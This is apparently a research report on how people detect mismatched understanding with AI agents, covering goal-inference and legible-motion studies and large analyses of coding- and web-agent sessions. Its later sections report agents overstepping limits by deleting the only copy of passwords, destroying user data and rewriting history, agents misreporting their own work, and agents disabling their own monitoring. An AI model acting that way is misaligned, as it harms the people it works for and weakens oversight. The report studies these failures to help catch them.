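If shared mental models let people predict each other's needs, teammates with shared models should often pass on information before anyone asks for it. Researchers can measure this with the anticipation ratio, which is the number of times members offer information divided by the number of times they request it. A low ratio suggests that members don't know what the others need.

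The ratio can be misleading as a sign of a mismatch, though. An assistant who asks "Do you want them deleted or just listed?" lowers it, even though asking is the quickest way to discover the mismatch. Complete silence is also hard to interpret. The theory began with the observation that expert teams can coordinate without talking, but two people who haven't noticed a misunderstanding may not talk either.

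Readback is a more direct method, in which the person who receives an instruction repeats it and the person who gave it listens for mistakes. In closed-loop communication, the sender then confirms or corrects the repeated instruction. Pilots and air traffic controllers do this with altitudes and headings, where the main danger is mishearing a number, and repeating the number exposes the error.

Repeating an instruction back is much less useful when the instruction has several meanings, because the repeated words fit all of them, as does an agent's polite acknowledgement. The assistant would have to say what he is going to do, for example "I'll keep the newest record in each group and delete the rest", so that the operator can object if she meant something else. This works only if she compares his reply with what she meant and doesn't approve it just because it sounds cooperative.

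### Four kinds of discrepancy

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, looked directly for misunderstandings in conversation. Twenty pairs of people played a video game in which they had to find and photograph objects from a tower. One player, the Spotter, was given written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The other, the Photographer, had better binoculars but knew about the targets only from what the Spotter said. The four eight-minute levels involved local law enforcement, mountain rescue, a beach patrol and a search for poachers. Fog or white noise interfered partway through each level.

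A language model transcribed the conversations, and people checked the transcripts. A second language model then tracked what each player believed and intended, and labelled four types of discrepancy. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz say this model performs as well as human annotators. The examples here apply the four types to the customer records.

| Type | Meaning | Example | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
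| Belief contradiction | One person believes something and the other believes the opposite | The operator thinks archived customers are excluded, and the assistant thinks they are included | A statement from each person |
| False belief | A belief conflicts with the known facts | The assistant thinks there is a backup, but there is none | One statement and the facts |
| Unsupported belief | Neither the known facts nor the other person's beliefs confirm or contradict it | The assistant thinks most duplicates came from the spring import, and nobody has checked | One statement and a search for evidence |
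| Omission | One person's model lacks something the other knows | The operator knows that families share email addresses, and the assistant does not | Knowledge of what should have come up |

The model detected 1,447 discrepancies, or more than two per minute of play. Each pair had between 44 and 176. Omissions were the most common type. Belief contradictions varied more from level to level, and many pairs had far fewer of them by the end. False and unsupported beliefs were rare, with usually no more than two in a level when they occurred.

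Many of these frequent discrepancies would not change what anyone did, so they are not mismatches in the sense that matters here. The game also deliberately gave the players different information, so each was bound to know things the other did not. A detector that flagged every omission would raise alarms almost constantly.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then tested whether a pair's early discrepancy counts predict its later ones. They used each pair's average count over the first three levels to forecast its count in the fourth. The correlation between forecast and actual counts was 0.56, and most forecasts were off by no more than five discrepancies. They warn that this may only reflect stable differences between teams. If some pairs always have many discrepancies and others few, the averages will predict the fourth level even if nothing in the earlier levels caused the later discrepancies.

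The forecast also predicts the number of discrepancies, not success at the task. To connect the two, the researchers scored two of the twenty pairs on how many target details they had explicitly confirmed seeing. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 and the other scored 5, but two pairs are too few to establish a link. Because the analysis doesn't account for when in a level each discrepancy arose, it also can't show whether the first minute was enough to identify a pair in trouble.

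Because omissions dominate, mismatches are hard to detect by listening. An observer can notice a contradiction by comparing two statements, but an omission leaves nothing to compare. If the operator does not mention that families share email addresses, she may have forgotten, assume that the assistant knows, or plan to tell him later. Suppose she says nothing about it in 95% of the cases where he doesn't know and in 90% of the cases where he does. Her silence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which makes it almost worthless as evidence that he doesn't know.

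Kowalyshyn and Scheutz inferred omissions by comparing what a player's role implied they should know with what their words suggested they did know. An observer can do this only with a prior idea of what each person needs to know. A checklist supplies that idea, but only for problems its writer foresaw. If the firm's procedure requires the operator to say which records may share an address, an observer can see when that line is left blank.

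### When one member is an AI agent

In a human team, each member builds a model of the others. With an AI system, this is often one-sided, according to *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026). Explanations of an AI's behaviour help people predict its errors, but the AI keeps no corresponding model of the person. For example, an operator who has learned that her agent tends to delete things can warn it, but the agent can't anticipate that she always has a colleague check the records first.

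The conversational signs also change. Lindley and colleagues cite research in which language models clarified and acknowledged less than people do, apparently taking common ground for granted. The reciprocal talk that distinguished good flight crews is also less informative, because a chatbot answers nearly every message whether or not it has understood. Lindley and colleagues cite another study in which users gave AI models little feedback, and that feedback was of low quality.

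One remedy is to give the agent the team's documents, but Lindley and colleagues argue that shared access to information does not amount to a shared understanding of what it means for the work at hand. This fits a 2026 study they describe, in which files of background information for agents raised costs and did not generally improve success. Their framework draws on two team studies and their experience with agents, and nobody has yet tested it prospectively.

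There is plenty of research on people working with agents, but few experiments detect a misalignment during the task, correct it, and measure how much the correction helps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* and found that they concentrated on roles, coordination and shared mental models.

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coach that watches a team and interrupts when its members seem to be following incompatible plans. Each participant worked online with a robot teammate and could not communicate with it. In one task they had to agree on which heavy box to lift together, and in the other they had to rescue seven flood victims, sometimes together and sometimes separately. Neither teammate could always see what the other was doing, but the coach could see everything.

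The coach learned from 40 earlier participants how people move when they intend to go to a particular box or rescue site. During the task it works backwards from the moves to the most likely intentions, and then estimates two scores: what the team will achieve if it carries on, and what it would achieve if both members followed the best joint plan. It interrupts only if

score with the best joint plan − score with the current plans > cost of interrupting + safety margin

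For the boxes, an interruption counted as one time step and the margin was five. The coach would therefore interrupt if agreement was likely to save eight steps, but not four. Unlike a simple count of discrepancies, this rule ignores differences that hardly affect the result.

Thirty people worked with the coach and thirty without it. In the box task, where a higher score means a faster finish, the coached group averaged 90.8 and the other group 78.6, after a deduction for time spent on interruptions. In the flood task, coached teams rescued 6.1 victims on average, compared with 5.3 for uncoached teams. The coach interrupted about four times per round in the box task and twice in the flood task.

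This is direct evidence that noticing incompatible plans during a task can improve the result, at least when the possible plans are a few known destinations. Seo and colleagues report the teams' scores but not how often the coach was right about what people intended, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. The coach also recommended the best next move each time it interrupted, and the other group had no coach, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of detecting a misalignment from the benefit of good advice.

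## Robots whose first movements show their goal

Seo and colleagues' coach inferred people's likely intentions from their moves. This reasoning is easiest to follow with a robot arm that reaches for one of two objects close together on a table. An observer can list the possible goals and measure how much effort each movement takes. If she asked for the green cup and the arm is reaching for the red one, her chance of stopping it depends on how early its movement reveals the goal.

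### Inferring a goal from part of a movement

The observer assumes that whoever is moving prefers cheap paths to expensive ones. For a reaching arm, the cost can simply be the length of the path. She then works out, for each object, how much longer the trip becomes because it passes through the point the hand has reached:

extra cost of a goal = cost of the movement so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

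Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a probability:

P(goal | movement so far) = P(goal) × e^(−extra cost of the goal) ÷ the sum of the same product over all goals

P(goal) is the goal's probability before the arm moves. Each extra unit of cost divides a goal's probability relative to the others by about 2.7.

Suppose the cups are 18 cm apart and the hand starts midway between them, 40 cm back, so each cup is 41 cm away. Both cups are equally likely to be the goal at first, and each centimetre of movement counts as one unit of cost. The hand heads straight for the green cup, and after 10 cm it is 31 cm from the green cup and 32.25 cm from the red one.

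| Distance moved | Total path if the goal is green | Total path if the goal is red | Extra cost of red | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 41 cm | 42.25 cm | 1.25 | 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.25) = 78% |
| 20 cm | 41 cm | 44.48 cm | 3.48 | 1 ÷ (1 + e^−3.48) = 97% |

The likelihood ratio in favour of green is about 3.5 at the first moment and 32 at the second. These figures depend on how strictly the observer expects the arm to keep to short paths. If she counts two centimetres as one unit, her probability for green at the first moment falls from 78% to 65%.

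Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in this way. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze with a wall and three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was on a stretch shared by the shortest paths to two of the goals, A and B, they rated the two about equally likely. They favored one once the dot had passed the wall and turned. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though its latest steps fitted both.

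A model that inferred the goal from the effort each path would take, and allowed the goal to change occasionally, correlated at 0.97 with the viewers' ratings. With a fixed goal, the correlation was 0.82. A crude rule based only on the dot's latest step reached 0.96 and failed badly only in cases like the untaken shortcut. An observer therefore needs the full calculation mainly when the latest steps are ambiguous but the earlier ones are clear.

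*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) extended the idea from movement to any task that planning software can describe, such as delivering parcels or breaking into a computer network. For each goal, the method compares the most efficient plan that includes the observed steps with the most efficient plan that does not. This can separate goals that the first formula scores equally. Suppose an agent on a grid steps up, and the possible goals are up and to the left, straight up, and up and to the right. The step doesn't lengthen the route to any of them. But avoiding it would lengthen only the route to the goal straight up, so that goal becomes the most likely.

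Ramírez and Geffner tested their program on network-intrusion problems with 15 possible goals on average. Given a tenth of the attacker's actions, the program always ranked the true goal first, though usually tied with another. In problems where an agent stacked blocks to spell one of 20 words, the same share of actions left about six words tied. However, the researchers sampled those actions from the plan instead of taking its opening steps, so the results don't show how early the goal became clear.

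### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility can conflict, although roboticists had tended to assume that a robot moving as people expect would also make its intentions clear. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A diary in its owner's usual scrawl is similarly predictable, but may be hard for anyone else to read.

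Predictable and legible motion conflict when the possible goals are close together. The most predictable path to the green cup is the straight one, because it is the shortest. But the first part of that path is also nearly the shortest way to the red cup. To be legible, the hand has to take a path it would not take to the red cup.

Suppose the hand swings outwards, so that after 10 cm it is 6 cm to the green side and 8 cm forward. The formula then gives green a probability of 96%, compared with 78% on the straight path. The whole trip is about 42.1 cm long instead of 41, but the observer is almost as sure after 10 cm as she would have been after 20 cm on the straight path.

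Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = sum of (probability of the true goal at time t × time remaining) ÷ sum of the times remaining

Software that maximises this score makes the arm exaggerate its movements, even without an explicit rule to do so. The closer together the objects are, the more the arm has to exaggerate. In a row of three objects, exaggeration doesn't help with the middle one, because a swing to either side suggests a neighbour. Showing the goal early can make the path longer, and it may also bring the hand closer to a nearby obstacle than an observer would expect.

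### What viewers inferred

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Each reached for one of two objects close together, either on a path with a higher mathematical score for predictability or on one with a higher score for legibility. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They got no points for a wrong answer, and more points for a right answer the earlier they gave it.

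The predictable paths matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The legible paths led to better guesses, with a mean score of 6.75 against 5.73. Guessing at a random moment would score about 2.5. Both results support the theory, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

The main difficulty was that people did not find the robot HERB's straight path more predictable than its curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and all five described different paths. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, another expected it to grasp from above, and a third expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula requires a cost function that matches the observer's expectations, but these five people did not share the same expectations.

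A second experiment tested how much exaggeration helps. It compared seven versions of the dot's path, from straight to extremely curved, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right with moderate exaggeration than with none or the most extreme. Those who saw the most extreme path were much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

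The formula cannot produce that answer, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals. To address this, Dragan and Srinivasa cap the cost of the path, so that the software never exaggerates beyond the range in which the formula describes people well. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) later found signs that predictable and legible motion improved performance and people's trust and comfort when a person and a robot shared a physical task.

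### Changing the layout instead of the movement

A designer can also arrange the surroundings so that even the shortest path reveals the goal early. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures how well a layout does this by its worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest path to one goal while those steps could also begin a shortest path to another.

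In the paper's example, a passenger enters an airport hall at the bottom and walks to one of two gates, moving one square at a time and never diagonally. If both gates are four rows up, one two columns to the left of the entrance and the other two columns to the right, each is six steps away.

| Path so far | Total steps to the left gate | Total steps to the right gate | Gates that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
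| 1 up | 6 | 6 | Both |
| 4 up | 6 | 6 | Both |
| 4 up, 1 left | 6 | 8 | Left |
| 1 left | 6 | 8 | Left |

The worst-case distinctiveness is 4, because a passenger can walk four squares up before having to turn. Another passenger might turn left at once and reveal the goal with the first step. The measure gives the most steps an efficient agent can take before revealing its goal, but not how often agents take that many.

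A barrier directly in front of the entrance would stop passengers from starting by walking up. Their first step would have to be to the left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness would fall to 0. Passengers would have fewer routes to choose from, but both gates would still be six steps away.

Keren and colleagues' software searches for changes of this kind by looking for the fewest actions to block, and it rejects any change that lengthens the shortest route to a goal. Often, no change can reveal the goal earlier without lengthening that route. The better of their two search methods found one in 47% of the problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% of delivery problems and 9% of block-stacking problems, though it did not finish every search within the 30-minute limit. Where none exists, an efficient agent may keep revealing its goal late unless someone accepts a longer route.

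The same analysis applies to the customer records. Listing the duplicates and deleting them both begin with reading and counting, so an efficient agent can take at least two steps before its actions must reveal its goal. The firm could keep a read-only copy of the table and allow reports to use only that copy. An agent that meant to delete records would then go straight to the live table, revealing its goal at the first step. But this holds only if the agent takes the shortest route. An agent that explored the copy first and turned to the live table later would initially look like one making a list.

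### Relaxing the assumptions

Several later versions of goal recognition design no longer require agents to behave perfectly or in full view. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) allows for agents that take detours, whether on purpose or naively. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) deals with actions that have uncertain outcomes. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) replaces the ideal agent with a model trained on human behavior. In an experiment, people heading for different goals shared fewer steps in layouts designed with this model than in the original layouts.

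A detour can also come from poor planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents that plan only a limited way ahead. Its method can infer a goal even when the agent backtracks or makes an error it can't undo. An observer using such a model is less likely to mistake clumsy work for work on a different task.

The fixed list of goals is harder to remove. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied people guessing which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. Its model proposes words that fit what the person has built so far, then discards those that would make the earlier moves irrational. The model was about as accurate as a calculation over hundreds of words and used far less computation. It also made the same mistake as people when the first few blocks suggested the wrong word. *Rational Inverse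 Reasoning* (2025) goes further and writes each candidate goal as a short program, so nobody has to list the goals beforehand. Such methods can still recognise only the goals they propose.

Another approach looks for landmarks, which are actions that any agent must take to reach a given goal, rather than measuring the agent's efficiency. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that counts how many of each goal's landmarks an agent has passed. This method can work even when the agent is inefficient, but landmarks can come late. For example, someone who watches for deleted records will be certain of the goal only once the records are gone.

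*SLOT-V* (2022) learns what observers expect instead of relying on a hand-written cost function. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, considers an observer whose understanding of the task differs from the planner's. It also extends legibility from arm movements to plans made of separate steps, which are closer to a software agent's work. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) scores each action by the ratio of its likelihood under the intended goal to its likelihood under the most easily confused alternative. A robot can use this score without planning its whole path in advance.

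Language models have so far been used in this research mainly to infer goals from actions. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, and the robot must infer which design the person has in mind. For each possible design, a language model generates plausible actions for the person, then compares them with what the person has done. This replaces an explicit cost function with the model's general knowledge of how people behave.

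A language-model agent would be legible in Dragan's sense if it chose first steps that ruled out other readings of its task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for legible agents, but uses the term for agents whose plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning people can understand. An agent could meet that standard by explaining every step clearly and still begin with several steps that fit two different tasks.

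## Developers' corrections in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real coding sessions for pushback, in which a developer corrects or objects to what the agent did. They used these messages to work out what the developer wanted. In a robot-arm experiment, by contrast, the researchers already know which object the arm is meant to reach.

The sessions come from two collections that together span 1,639 code repositories. One consists of chat logs that developers exported with the tool SpecStory and published alongside their code. The other comes from the dataset presented in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers developers who opted into the logging tool Entire.io. Some agents worked inside a code editor, with the developer steering closely. Others ran from the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work.

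Tang and colleagues counted a misalignment only if a developer's pushback made it visible. Developers also object to bugs, so the count includes more than mismatched understandings of the task. It also leaves out mismatches that the developer didn't notice or fixed without commenting.

### From chat logs to labelled episodes

A language model, GPT-5.4, analyzed the logs in three passes. It first wrote a short account of each suspected episode, with quotations. It then checked whether the quotations supported each account, and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 suspected episodes. Finally, it labelled the form, cause and harm of each remaining episode, and how it ended.

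Many of the rejected accounts reflected the model's standards for how an agent should behave. About 20% described the agent as misunderstanding the developer, although the developer had corrected nothing. Another 15% criticised unrequested work to which nobody had objected. The largest group, 36%, were claims that the agent had not done something. The agent might have done it unseen, because chat logs can omit an agent's commands and file edits. The logs are therefore also an imperfect record of an agent's first actions, and sometimes contain only its description of what it did.

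In the researchers' own check, 93% of the episodes the model kept were genuine. When they removed the list of reasons for rejecting an account from the second pass, the model kept 74% of accounts instead of 56%, but 27 of the 30 extra accounts they read were false positives.

To test the labels, two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes. They agreed 78% of the time and then settled their differences. The model matched the settled labels 82% of the time on average, but only 72% for the cause of an episode and 64% for the severity of the damage. The results on what went wrong are therefore more reliable than those on why it happened or how severe the damage was.

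### Misread intent, broken constraints and overreach

An episode could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column applies this report's definition of a mismatch.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Is it a mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.33% | Only if it missed or misunderstood the constraint |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Yes |
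| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Only if the two disagreed about what counts as finished |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | No |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Not by itself |
| Did unrequested extra work | 10.20% | Only if it thought the developer wanted or allowed the work |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% | No |

When agents misread what a developer wanted, they had usually filled a gap in the request with something plausible, and had rarely misunderstood the whole request. In 44.10% of these episodes, the model attributed the error to an underspecified instruction. One developer, working on a web page of popular memes, asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the reader scrolls down. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, and the agent replied that there was no need to.

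In this case, an early sign of the misunderstanding appeared before the developer complained, when the agent listed making the page scrollable as one of its steps. A developer who pictured numbered pages could have objected to the word "scrollable". But the list arrived in the same reply as the finished feature, so the developer had no chance to object before the agent built it.

Broken constraints are a different failure, because the developer has already said what the agent must or must not do. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the required approval. The model labeled the cause of 73.68% of these episodes as a failure to follow instructions. It used this label when the log showed no more specific cause, so an unknown share of these episodes are mismatches.

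The two failures are sometimes hard to tell apart. One developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent's change to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data, and a later change would have deleted it again. Tang and colleagues' pipeline labelled this a broken constraint, but described the constraint as one the agent should have inferred once the loss was visible. On that description, the agent first misjudged what the developer would allow.

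Overreach, or unrequested extra work, overlaps with misread intent even more. In one episode, a developer asked an agent why the second slide in a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides to a narrower format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen. This episode has both labels, as do 39.29% of overreach episodes.

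Misread intent and overreach also tend to occur in the same session. Tang and colleagues measured this by lift, which is how often two things occur together divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. The lift was 1.39, the strongest association between any two kinds of failure. If agents misread intent in 20% of all sessions, for example, they would do so in about 28% of sessions with overreach. The increase is modest, and in a long session the two failures may concern different requests.

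An experiment gives better evidence that overreach often starts with an agent misjudging its scope. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code went beyond its permission in 17.1% of scenarios without that statement, and in none of the same scenarios with it.

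In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. Three of the four coding agents that Qu and colleagues tried on this folder destroyed the passwords. An agent that respects a stated limit but crosses an unstated one has probably misjudged the limit. The operator at the mail-order firm could therefore prevent much of the risk by adding a sentence stating the limit, if she realised it was necessary.

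An agent can also misread what it has permission to do. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safeguards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both cases, the agent had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

### Four early actions

Tang and colleagues describe four kinds of action that can appear early in a task that goes wrong. Each can also appear when the task goes well, as the invented examples in the last column show.

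| Early action | What happened in the sessions | When it would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Editing after a question | The agent changed the slides when the developer had asked why one looked as it did | The developer asks why a button is broken and hopes for a repair |
| Widening the set of files | The agent treated a narrow task as licence to edit more of the project | The task is to rename a function that many files use |
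| Adding infrastructure | The agent turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration workflow | The project's rules require that workflow for every change |
| Acting before reading the relevant state | The agent blamed stale stored data for a build failure that came from a particular file | The agent read the file earlier in the session |

Acting too soon accounted for 41.01% of the episodes in which agents misdiagnosed the project. In such episodes, the agent may know exactly what the developer wants but be wrong about the code. A developer who sees an agent start editing without reading anything has reason to stop it, but can't yet tell whether it will get the request or the code wrong. Chat logs can also omit file reads, which makes it hard to judge from a log whether an agent read a file first.

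The other three actions concern the scope of the work or permission to do it, so they are closer to the mismatches this report covers. A developer can check for them without understanding the agent's code. For example, to notice that an agent started editing in response to a question, she only needs to know what she asked and that a file changed.

### Why pushback gives no false-alarm rate

Tang and colleagues' collection includes sessions without objections, but they labelled the agent's behaviour only in episodes where the developer objected. Their study therefore can't show how often the same behaviour drew no objection, which is needed to judge whether it is a reliable warning. As an invented example, suppose a developer asks an agent 1,000 questions about her code, and the agent edits files after 200 of them. If she objects to 40 of the edits and accepts the other 160, four out of five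 warnings based on those edits would be false. A study based only on her objections would include the 40 edits and miss the 160.

In the pagination case, for example, the developer phrased the request as a question, and the agent responded by changing the code. The developer objected to the kind of pagination, but apparently not to the edit itself.

The accounts that the model rejected give a rough hint of how common harmless extra work is. About 2,060 of them (15%) criticised unrequested work that the developer hadn't objected to, compared with about 1,640 genuine episodes of overreach. The researchers had told the model to record only work that developers objected to, so it probably left out many more cases. Some of those developers were presumably pleased with the extra work, and others may not have noticed it.

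Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, counted how often agents edited files in response to questions, without relying on developers to object. They cut 100 real SWE-chat sessions partway through and had a language model take the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files in 6 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31.

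Lim and Neo used the language model a second time to judge whether a change had occurred, and a person checked ten of its judgments. The person disagreed with three, in which the agent had changed only comments or documents. After weighting the sample to represent all the sessions, Lim and Neo estimated the precision of the judgments at 0.55. The rate of edits to working code may therefore be little more than half the reported figures, though ten cases are too few to be sure.

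These counts measure how often agents edit after a question, but not how often the edit is unwelcome. The simulated user had no goal beyond the literal question, whereas a person who asks why a program is slow often wants it made faster. In one session, the user asked about a better way to handle builds. Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and then edited a file. A developer who could see that reasoning would have had a clearer warning than the edit gave.

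Counting pushback also misses corrections that developers make themselves. A developer who spots a small error in an editor may just fix it, but is more likely to complain about a broken rule. The table therefore shows shares of the problems developers complained about, and the shares among all problems may differ. Tang and colleagues found 13 episodes per 100 user messages in code editors and 5 on the command line. Agents on the command line may make fewer mistakes, or developers who have handed over a larger task may see fewer of them. The agents and tasks also differed between the two settings.

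In the study, when a session had a misalignment, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. A developer who has just corrected an agent therefore has some reason to watch its next session more closely, whatever the agent does first.

### What the errors cost and who corrected them

In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, mostly when an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it.

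The model did worst at labeling severity, so the line between lost effort and reversible damage is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' labels differed mainly on that line. With either model, the share of damage that was hard to reverse was below 2%.

The harm was low partly because developers were paying attention. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99%, or about 45 episodes, the agent corrected itself. Developers took over most often when the agent had overreached, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to remove.

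The self-correction figure is low partly because the researchers chose episodes in which developers objected, and when an agent notices its mistake first, the developer usually has no reason to object. The differences between kinds of error are still informative. Agents themselves corrected about a fifth of the malformed commands that had a visible resolution, often because the computer had returned an error message. An agent that builds infinite scrolling when the developer wanted another kind of pagination gets no error message, and all the tests it writes may pass.

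### Interruptions and discarded code

A developer can also stop an agent while it is working. By September 2026, SWE-chat contained almost 18,000 sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one message from the developer and everything the agent does in response. Developers pushed back after about 46% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%.

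The 46% is about nine times the rate that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though the two studies' data overlap. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because Baumann and colleagues count every report of a failure and every change of direction, including a developer's change of mind. The model that labelled their messages agreed with people only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Their figure measures how much developers steer the agent, and an unknown part of that steering comes from mismatches.

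Half of all turns lasted about 20 seconds or less. A developer who pushes back at the end of such a turn does so within seconds of its start, but the agent may already have changed files. Developers can also interrupt before a turn ends. In one session, a developer asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project. The agent began running installation commands instead of editing the file, and the developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The sign of a misunderstanding appeared in the first commands and took no expertise to spot, but it could have been a false alarm, since a careful agent might install a program to check that the README's instructions work.

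Developers interrupted especially often just as the agent moved from planning to execution. The step that ends Claude Code's plan mode made up 0.1% of all agent actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. At that point the developer can read what the agent intends to do before any code changes. This is also a natural place to pause, so the figure doesn't show how often the plan itself revealed a misunderstanding.

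Discarded code gives a rough idea of how much developers correct agents without objecting. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote remained in the code that developers saved to the project. Developers deleted most of the rest. A deleted line may have been faulty, unwanted or part of an experiment, so the deletions can't be counted as mismatches. When an agent wrote nearly all the code in a session, 65.0% of its lines remained, but those developers may have checked the work less carefully.

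The overall figure was 44.3% in the April 2026 release. Agents may have improved since then, but the dataset also grew from 205 repositories to 707 and now includes a larger share of agents other than Claude Code.

Entire.io publishes a session's log only if the developer saves some of the resulting code. Both studies may therefore be missing some of the worst misunderstandings, in which the developer threw away everything the agent did.

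## Users who take over from web agents

Developers often read what a coding agent has done only after it stops. A web agent is easier to follow because the user can watch it click through pages she could use herself. She can also take control at any point. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded when people take over.

Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with CowPilot, a Chrome extension that used the language model GPT-4o. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten. CowPilot highlighted each click or text entry before making it. Participants could let CowPilot proceed, pause it, or act in its place. If they acted in its place, they could then return control or keep it. On the standard tasks, CowPilot took about 13 seconds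 per step, which left people a little time to look at each proposal.

The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks, with 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The human count is doubtful because the paper also gives averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per chosen task, which would add up to only about 500.

### What made people step in

Some participants stepped in because the agent was doing the task badly. In one case, it chose a location filter from a menu before it had finished searching for the product. In others, it repeated a useless action until the participant intervened. People also took over when the agent couldn't operate a page, for example because it had a captcha. Some stopped the agent before it had made a mistake, because it had failed at the task before or because one would be impossible to undo.

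Other interventions concerned what the participant wanted. Agents overlooked stated requirements, such as a $100 limit for a pair of shoes. They also filled gaps in requests, so if a participant asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, the agent could choose one they didn't want.

The toothpaste is the clearest mismatch among these examples. An agent that ignores a price limit may have missed it or prioritized something else, as with the broken constraints in coding sessions. The early filter may just have been clumsy. Guo and colleagues don't report how often each reason occurred, so the share of interventions that came from mismatches is unknown.

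### Preferences that appear with the first choice

Participants said that they often left a preference unstated until they saw the agent act against it. They therefore learned about their own wishes, as well as the agent's reading of the task, from its first visible choice. The operator at the mail-order firm might see an archived customer in the agent's first group of duplicates, and only then realise that she wanted just the spring import.

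As with a requirement added midway, it is seldom clear from the record whether the user had the preference from the start. A shopper may have forgotten to name her usual toothpaste, or she may have had no preference until she saw a brand she disliked.

An agent's choice can also create agreement where there was none. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent argued for. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

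An operator who lets the agent's first choice stand may therefore have already wanted it, or may have come to want it because the agent proposed it. A proposal probably sways someone buying toothpaste less than it swayed the analysts. They heard an argument for one of two good options, whereas a shopper may already have a favourite and a web agent may click on a product without arguing for it.

### Four styles of intervention

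Guo and colleagues described each participant by four measures: how often they stepped in, how many steps they took compared with the agent, how far into the task those steps came, and how often they handed control back. A clustering program then sorted the participants into four groups.

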